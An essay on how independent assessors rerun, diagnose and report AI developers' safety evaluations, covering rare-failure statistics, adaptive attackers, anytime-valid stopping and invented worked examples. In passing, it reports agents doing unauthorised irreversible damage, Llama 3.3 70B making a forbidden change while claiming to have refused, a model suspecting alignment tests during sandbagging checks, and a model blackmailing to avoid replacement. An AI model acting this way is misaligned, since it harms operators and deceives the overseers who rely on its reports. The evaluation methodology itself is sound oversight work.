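The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 59 attempts were six ideas, each reworded about ten times. A filter that blocks one version of an idea may well block the others, so the later versions add little evidence. In the worst case, the test contains only six independent attempts, and the upper bound is 39% instead of 5%. If attempts that share an approach or an attacker tend to succeed or fail together, the assessor should count the different approaches and attackers, rather than the individual attempts, as the sample size.

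A deeper problem is that the formula assumes a fixed success rate, but real attackers adapt. They learn from each failure which phrases the filter catches and which the model lets through. An attacker might fail 59 times while learning the defences, succeed on the 60th attempt, and then reuse the method, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.5. There is therefore no single success rate to bound, and making 2,995 attempts instead of 59 doesn't fix this if the people making the extra attempts have less skill or patience than the attackers who matter.

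An assessor can partly solve this by treating a whole campaign, such as one team working for a week, as a single attempt. The results would then apply to teams of that skill with that much time. But three unsuccessful campaigns would still leave an upper bound of 63% on the success rate, and an assessor could rarely run enough campaigns to get a low bound. It is more useful to report how much effort the attackers spent, what they learned and how close they came.

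### Damage that a single run misses

Rare failures are also a problem in tests of AI agents. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), Khurdi tested how often agents did irreversible damage in a simulated business system. Nine models attempted 20 tasks in 2,128 runs. Each model usually attempted a task 8 or 16 times, always starting from a fresh copy of the database. Software compared the database before and after each run to find harmful changes outside the task's scope. In the main task, for instance, the agent was supposed to wait for a board's approval before making a change.

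No model did damage on every run of any task, so one clean run is poor evidence of safety. In the development set, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time on average across the 13 model-task pairs where the model sometimes did damage. In a separate set of models that Khurdi held back for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%. Khurdi reports that set as underpowered because it had only five such pairs, short of the minimum of eight set in advance.

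The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs, or about 16%. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 84% of the time, and an assessor would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once.

Given these numbers, a match between single runs can be misleading. If a developer and an assessor each ran that task once, both would see a clean run about 71% of the time and agree on a wrong conclusion about the model.

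Khurdi's conclusion that testing before release can't certify agents of this kind seems too strong. Eighteen runs would probably include at least one failure if the agent fails 16% of the time, and 299 runs would probably include one if it fails 1% of the time. Repeated testing can therefore rule out failures above a chosen rate, if someone pays for the runs. The results also don't show how common such failures are in real work, because Khurdi used only one simulated system and designed the tasks so that damage would be frequent but not certain.

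Repeating a test also doesn't help if the grader checks the wrong evidence. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the unauthorised change but wrote that it had refused. Two assessors who read only the transcripts could both have graded all 12 as safe refusals.

### High agreement and an unresolved risk

Two results can agree almost completely without ruling out a rare risk. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reran tests of code that AI agents had already written. The tests measure coding ability rather than safety, but the rerun is a good example of setting rules in advance and following them.

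In the first study, the researchers checked whether grading code without network access would make the grader reject solutions it had previously accepted. It rejected none of the 281 usable solutions, but switching off the network changed the set-up for only 59 of them, so the other 222 gave no evidence about this risk. With no rejections among 59, the upper bound on the rejection rate is 4.95%, the same as for test B. The researchers had wanted to know whether the rate reached 3%, and ruling that out would have taken 99 such solutions with no rejections. The 59 solutions also came from only 25 tasks. If tasks are the independent units, the upper bound on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%.

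The second study used the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 stored evaluations six times each, for 11,574 runs. The best agent and the ranking of three versions of the system stayed the same. One of the researchers then repeated all the runs on a second machine, and 99.49% of the individual verdicts matched.

Most people would call that a successful replication. But before reading the second machine's verdicts, the researchers had registered a stricter criterion, which also required every evaluation that had differed from the archive on the first machine to differ on the second. Seven of the 23 didn't, so the researchers reported that the criterion was not met. If they had chosen the criterion afterwards, they could easily have accepted 99.49% as enough.

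An assessor shouldn't expect safety test results to agree this well. These reruns used stored code and never called a model, so they left out random word choice and most other causes of variation in a live test.

### False alarms across four reruns

With a 5% false alarm rate, an assessor will wrongly find a mismatch in one of every 20 honest reruns, on average. The assessor in the invented example reruns four tests, so if false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Cen and Alur warn that this chance also grows when auditors repeat an audit over time, even if they use fresh data each time.

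The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the four tests, allowing each a false alarm rate of 1.25%, which keeps the overall rate just under 5%. For test A with the same questions, the margin would grow from 3.9 to 5.0 points, and the seven-point difference would still be a mismatch. But the assessor would miss more real errors, and a missed error may be worse than a false alarm when the hazard is a biological weapon. For severe hazards, an assessor could reasonably keep the 5% rate for each test, as long as it states the overall false alarm rate of 18.5% and treats a first mismatch as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that the developer was wrong.

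Repeating only the test that failed doesn't help much if the developer's original score was the unlucky one. This is more likely if the assessor picked the test because its score looked surprisingly low. Some low scores are due to bad luck, so the rerun will tend to come out higher even if nobody made a mistake. The assessor can reduce this effect by comparing its result with the average of several original runs, if the developer has them.

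### Stopping early without cheating

An assessor that tries to save runs by checking for a significant difference as it goes, and stopping as soon as it finds one, will raise far too many false alarms. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the false alarm rate is about 14%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking without limit is certain to find a "significant" result eventually, even if there is no real difference.

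An assessor can use a method that stays valid however often they check the results. It works like a series of bets against the developer's claim. The assessor starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes the whole running total on each new result, at odds that would be fair if the claim were just barely true. This running total is called an e-process. If the claim is true, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the assessor can stop and reject the claim as soon as it does. The threshold is one divided by the chosen false alarm rate, so a 1% rate requires a total of 100. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same mathematics to estimate a model's error rate in a way that stays valid while testing continues.

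Suppose the assessor's random draw picks the invented test C, and the claim is that the model refuses at least 90% of spam requests. The assessor suspects that the true rate is nearer 80% and bets accordingly:

- Each refusal multiplies the total by 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89.
- Each time the model helps, the total is multiplied by 0.20 / 0.10, or 2.

If the model actually refuses 90% of requests, these gains and losses cancel out on average. But suppose it helps with 7 of the first 22 requests and refuses the other 15. The total is then 2⁷ × 0.89¹⁵, or about 22. That is over 20, so the assessor can reject the claim without sending the other 78 requests.

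The assessor can also change its bets as it learns, provided it places each bet before seeing the result. It can even concentrate on the kind of request that seems to get through. It is then testing whether the model meets the standard on every sizeable group of requests, rather than the average refusal rate, because it has deliberately picked hard cases.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and it needed fewer cases than auditors using a fixed plan to show that the system fell below an 83% standard. In simulations with science questions, an auditor given the location of the weakness in advance needed only about 15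 to 25 cases. The researchers haven't yet tested the method with human auditors, and neither experiment involved a safety test.

Stopping early works much better for finding a failure than for declaring a pass. Zhou and colleagues also test the opposite claim, that the auditor's search will eventually find a weakness, and count rejecting it as a pass. They prove that no valid method can usefully reject this claim before the auditor has used up a preset budget, because its remaining attempts might still find a weakness. In their simulations, auditors with weak search strategies often passed systems that did have a weakness. An assessor attacking test B's safeguards could therefore stop at the first confirmed success, but would have to finish its planned attempts before reporting that the safeguards had held.

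## Interpreting and reporting agreement and disagreement

When the assessor reran the invented test A on the same 300 questions, the model scored 49%, compared with 42% in the developer's run. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large, so something probably differed between the two runs. The assessor could easily have made a mistake, since it had days to learn a set-up the developer had used for months. The assessor shouldn't describe the gap as the developer's error until it finds the cause.

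### Finding the cause of a mismatch

Under the hypothetical time estimates used earlier, rerunning tests A, B and C and the virology test takes 13.5 of the assessor's 16 days. That leaves 2.5 days for diagnosis, so the assessor should start with the quickest checks.

| Step | What it can rule out | What to do if this is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Confirm the checkpoint and settings | A different model, question set, budget or safeguard setting | Correct the developer's result if it described its own run wrongly; otherwise rerun with the right settings |
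| 2. Compare transcripts question by question | Cut-off replies, refusals, failed requests, broken tools | Correct whichever run contains the fault |
| 3. Regrade both sets with one grader | Differences in grading | Correct the result if the original grading was wrong; qualify it if both graders' standards are defensible |
| 4. Exchange harnesses | Differences in prompts, tools or installation | Qualify both results by naming the harness |
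| 5. Add runs | Chance | Report the averages and their margins; leave the result open if the gap remains unexplained |

In the invented test C, the model helped with 7 of the first 22 spam requests, although the developer had reported 97 refusals in 100. Suppose the developer's logs show that its staff left an experimental spam filter on during the original test, and customers won't have that filter. Someone could find this out by reading the logs for an hour. The developer should then correct its claim, because it measured the 97% refusal rate on a version of the product that customers won't get.

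Settings can also go wrong without either party noticing. Epoch AI is a research institute that runs many public tests. Its post *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a case in which the service relaying requests to Amazon's servers didn't pass on a model's reasoning setting properly, so the model performed the same at all three levels of effort. Other companies' servers cut replies short at a lower limit than the companies advertised.

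The assessor should also confirm which version of the developer's figure it is comparing with its own. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that one score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI said that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. The assessor can avoid this problem by keeping a dated copy of the developer's results.

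Comparing transcripts is useful even when the totals agree. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems, one through the web app and one through Epoch AI's usual harness. Each run solved six problems, but together they solved eight, so both runs solved only four of the same problems.

Suppose the checkpoint and recorded settings for test A match, but the two runs got different marks on 37 questions, 29 of them in the rerun's favour. The assessor can start by reading those 37 pairs of answers rather than all 600 answers. In 19 of the pairs, the model gave essentially the same correct answer both times, but the original grader rejected it. The developer had updated its AI grader between the runs and hadn't recorded the version. When the assessor regrades both full sets with the newer grader, the developer's total rises from 126 to 145,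 or 48.3%, while the assessor's stays at 147. The developer should correct its original figure of 42%, which made the model look safely below the 50% threshold.

Regrading stored answers helps only if the model was given the correct question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 the organization found faults affecting two of its hardest mathematics problems. One fault was in the grader, so staff regraded stored answers. The other was in the wording of the problem, so they ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10%.

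If regrading doesn't explain a gap, each party can run the other's harness. This is worth trying even after a strict rerun, because the assessor may have had to rebuild part of the developer's software from instructions. If each harness gives the same score whoever runs it, the difference between the harnesses probably explains the gap. If the developer gets the lower score with either harness, the cause is more likely to be the servers or the test environment. The invented assessor doesn't have enough time left for a full exchange of test A, so it would have to use a sample of questions.

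More runs come last because they are expensive and tell the assessor only about chance.

### Correcting, qualifying or leaving a result open

A developer should correct a result if it made a mistake in running, scoring or describing its own test. If the developer's and the third party's results are both right but come from different conditions, each should be reported with its conditions, such as "56% with a search tool, 51% without". The safety conclusion should be based on the conditions closest to what an attacker could arrange, even if neither party used them in its main run.

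Some gaps remain unexplained because the records no longer exist or nobody will share them. In 2024, Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against a claimed 65%. It believes that different settings explain the gap, but it couldn't identify the source because, it says, evaluators often don't report their prompts and temperatures. More runs probably wouldn't have helped. Epoch AI wrote in a later post on benchmarking that developers' scores on this test match independent ones.

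Leaving a disagreement unresolved can reward poor record-keeping, because a developer that lost its transcripts avoids a correction. For a severe hazard, it seems reasonable for the developer to act on the more worrying figure until someone resolves the difference between the two.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

One well-documented public mismatch concerns mathematics rather than safety. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult, mostly private mathematics problems, when most rivals solved around 2%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published a result of about 10% for o3 on 18 April 2025. The model is now long out of date, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on a corrected version of the main problem set.

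Chance doesn't explain the difference. For separate sets of 180 and 290 problems, the sizes that the two parties used, the 95% margin would be about 7 points, and the gap was about 15. That leaves three main explanations:

- The problem set had changed. Epoch AI says OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while its own evaluation used 290. If the larger set included all of the original 180, the roughly 45 correct answers behind OpenAI's figure would still come to 15.5% of it. On that assumption, the change of problems could account for much of the gap but not all of it.
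- OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better harness. Epoch AI suggested both, but it had no part in OpenAI's runs. Its own limits were fairly tight: a table in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a budget of 100,000 tokens for its evaluation of the related o4-mini model that April. Epoch AI raised the budget tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly exceeded it.
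- The model had changed. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released was a different model from the one it had previewed in December, and that the preview's level of computing power wasn't available to users.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) supports the explanation that differences in the model and its computing power affected the scores. On a set of visual puzzles, the preview of o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing, while the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. These figures don't separate the effect of the model from that of the computing. The preview was also trained on 75% of the puzzle dataset, which makes the comparison harder to apply to FrontierMath.

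OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath made the disagreement look worse. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and can see all but 50 of them with their solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who wrote problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This much access is a good reason to suspect contamination, but contamination alone wouldn't obviously explain why Epoch AI measured a lower score, since OpenAI could see most of the problems in both sets.

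Questions that the developer has never seen allow a partial check on whether access to the other questions helped its model. Of the eight very hard problems that GPT-5 Pro solved in at least one run, five were among the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see and three were among the 28 that it could. This gives no sign that access helped GPT-5 Pro, although eight problems is a very small sample.

On this evidence, OpenAI needed to qualify its figure rather than correct it. The figure may well have been accurate for the December model with a large budget, but it was a poor guide to the performance customers could get. Nobody outside OpenAI could explain the discrepancy much further without access to that model and its transcripts.

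*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites research showing that third parties often get substantially lower scores than developers report. For safety evaluations, the discrepancy would probably be reversed, because a developer gains from a high score in mathematics, which helps sell the model, but from a low score on a test of weapons knowledge. An assessor should therefore be more suspicious when a rerun of the weapons test produces a higher score than the developer reported.

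### When both runs share a flaw

Even if OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed about o3, both figures could have been wrong as measures of mathematical ability. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores then rose for all models, but their ranking stayed similar. Such errors matter little if people only want to know which model is better, but much more when a safety decision depends on whether a score is above a fixed threshold.

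OpenAI found similar problems in SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark it had recommended to others. Models must make changes to real software projects, and the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. A faithful rerun would reproduce the grading errors, because some tests reject working solutions for lacking details that were not in the instructions, and others check too little and accept incomplete work.

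The 30% is a rough estimate. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so they may have missed some broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. Unsolvable is a narrower category than broken, since a task with a lenient test is broken but easy to pass.

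If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes could be due to lenient tests and others to copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Two parties who gave models the same access to those histories could agree on an inflated score.

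The shared flaw can also be the model's behaviour. In Apollo Research's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5, described earlier, the model answered at least 99.6% of questions correctly, but 52% of the samples showed signs that it suspected an alignment test. A second run would probably reproduce both the scores and these signs, so agreement between the runs would add little evidence. An assessor who repeats such a test should count the signs in both sets of transcripts and report the counts beside the scores.

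Shared flaws can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests of scheming for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers closed off a model's milder options until blackmail looked like the best way to avoid replacement. Repeating that scenario would probably produce blackmail again, but without a control version, the assessor still couldn't tell whether the model was inclined to blackmail people or was following cues in the story. Researchers reply that such tests are meant to show what a model might do under pressure, and the institute acknowledged that its criticisms don't apply to every study.

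After a successful rerun, the assessor should claim only that it reproduced the score, not that it confirmed the model's safety. Any flaw in the questions would recur in every rerun, but reading even 20 questions with a subject expert could reveal it.

### Whether to spend the budget on new tests

These cases are a good argument for designing new tests instead. A third party that spent a week rerunning SWE-bench Pro would have learned little about whether its tasks were fair. New tests can also avoid contamination and cover dangers the developer never considered.

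*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes a related case for long, realistic tasks outside standardised benchmarks. It argues that standardisation limits how well benchmarks measure what the most capable models can do. A few open-ended attempts might show an assessor that a model can complete a dangerous task, whatever its score on multiple-choice questions.

When a new test disagrees with the developer's, the cause is hard to identify. If the assessor's own questions and harness gave 55% where the developer got 42%, the developer could say that the new questions were easier, and the assessor couldn't tell whether the original grader was faulty. Rerunning test A revealed the faulty grader because the questions and the rest of the set-up stayed the same.

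Open-ended tests make agreement and disagreement even harder to interpret. *Open-World Evaluations* acknowledges that other groups may be unable to reproduce the runs exactly and that, with only a few runs, chance can affect the results more than differences between AI agents do.

The choice should depend on what the assessor doubts. If it thinks the developer may have made mistakes running its tests, reruns and regrading are the better use of time. If it thinks the tests are contaminated, too easy or aimed at the wrong danger, it should write new ones. When nobody outside the company has checked any of the results, it seems sensible to begin with a few reruns, because one faulty grader or harness can distort many scores. Once the graders and harnesses have worked correctly across several releases, the assessor will usually learn less from another rerun than from a new test.

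### What the report should disclose

Readers of the assessor's report can't judge a list of successful reruns without knowing what else the assessor might have checked. The report should include:

- The full list of tests, including those that the developer ran but didn't publish. If some names are too sensitive to print, the report can give their number and subject.
- The selection rule, and which tests the assessor chose by rank, drew at random or took from the developer's suggestions.
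- Tests and materials that the assessor requested and the developer refused, with the reasons given.
- Departures from the original procedure, however small they seem.
- The match rule and the date on which the assessor fixed it. Comparisons that the assessor thought of later belong in the report too, labelled as such.
- All results, including abandoned runs, failed requests and inconclusive verdicts. Epoch AI, for example, says that it scored 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's 290 mathematics answers as wrong because the requests kept failing.
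- Redactions, who asked for them and whether they removed evidence behind a conclusion.
- What remains unchecked, including assumptions that no rerun could test.

The report should also disclose any payment from the developer. Epoch AI, for example, states on its results page that xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but that Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept control of what it published.

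The developer should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues support this, provided the developer has no undue influence over the conclusions. When the public gets a redacted version, they suggest giving the full one to boards, executives and sometimes regulators. They also recommend specifying the conditions under which findings hold, and treating the findings as lapsed when those conditions change. If a model's safeguards change every few weeks, a conclusion without such conditions could soon mislead people.

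### A model statement for the invented assessment

Everything in this statement is invented. It assumes that the three unreported tests were attacks on earlier versions of test B's safeguards, and that the grader at fault in test A had also marked the virology answers.

> The developer ran fifteen safety tests on this model and reported twelve. The other three were attacks that had broken earlier versions of the safeguards, and the developer refused the assessor's request for their transcripts on security grounds. The assessor reran four of the reported tests and fixed its match rules before each rerun. It chose test A (dangerous bacteria), test B (layered safeguards) and the virology test because severe hazards and the release decision depended on them, and drew test C (spam) at random from the other nine. On test A, the developer reported 42% and the rerun gave 49%, which was inconclusive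 under both match rules. Most of the gap came from a fault in the developer's grader. When the assessor scored both runs with the same grader, a comparison it had not planned, the results were 48.3% and 49%, and neither shows that the model is below the 50% threshold. On the virology test, the developer reported 56%, which regrading raised to 58.5%, and the rerun gave 59%. This result is also inconclusive, because chance could put the model on either side of the 60% threshold. On test B, a further 59 attempts all failed. With the original 59, this suggests a success rate below about 2.5%, provided the attempts were independent, but attackers who adapt their methods could do better. On test C, the model helped with 7 of the first 22 requests, so the claim that it refuses at least 90% failed. The original test had used a filter that customers will not have. The reruns of test A and the virology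 test used a newer version of the grader than the original runs did, and the assessor knows of no other departures. At the developer's request, it removed two example questions, which did not affect any conclusion. The assessor did not rerun the other eight reported tests, try to raise the biology scores with better prompts, or establish whether test B relied on attacks that the developer had already learned to block. The evidence does not support releasing this model without the extra biological safeguards. This conclusion applies only to the checkpoint and safeguards tested.
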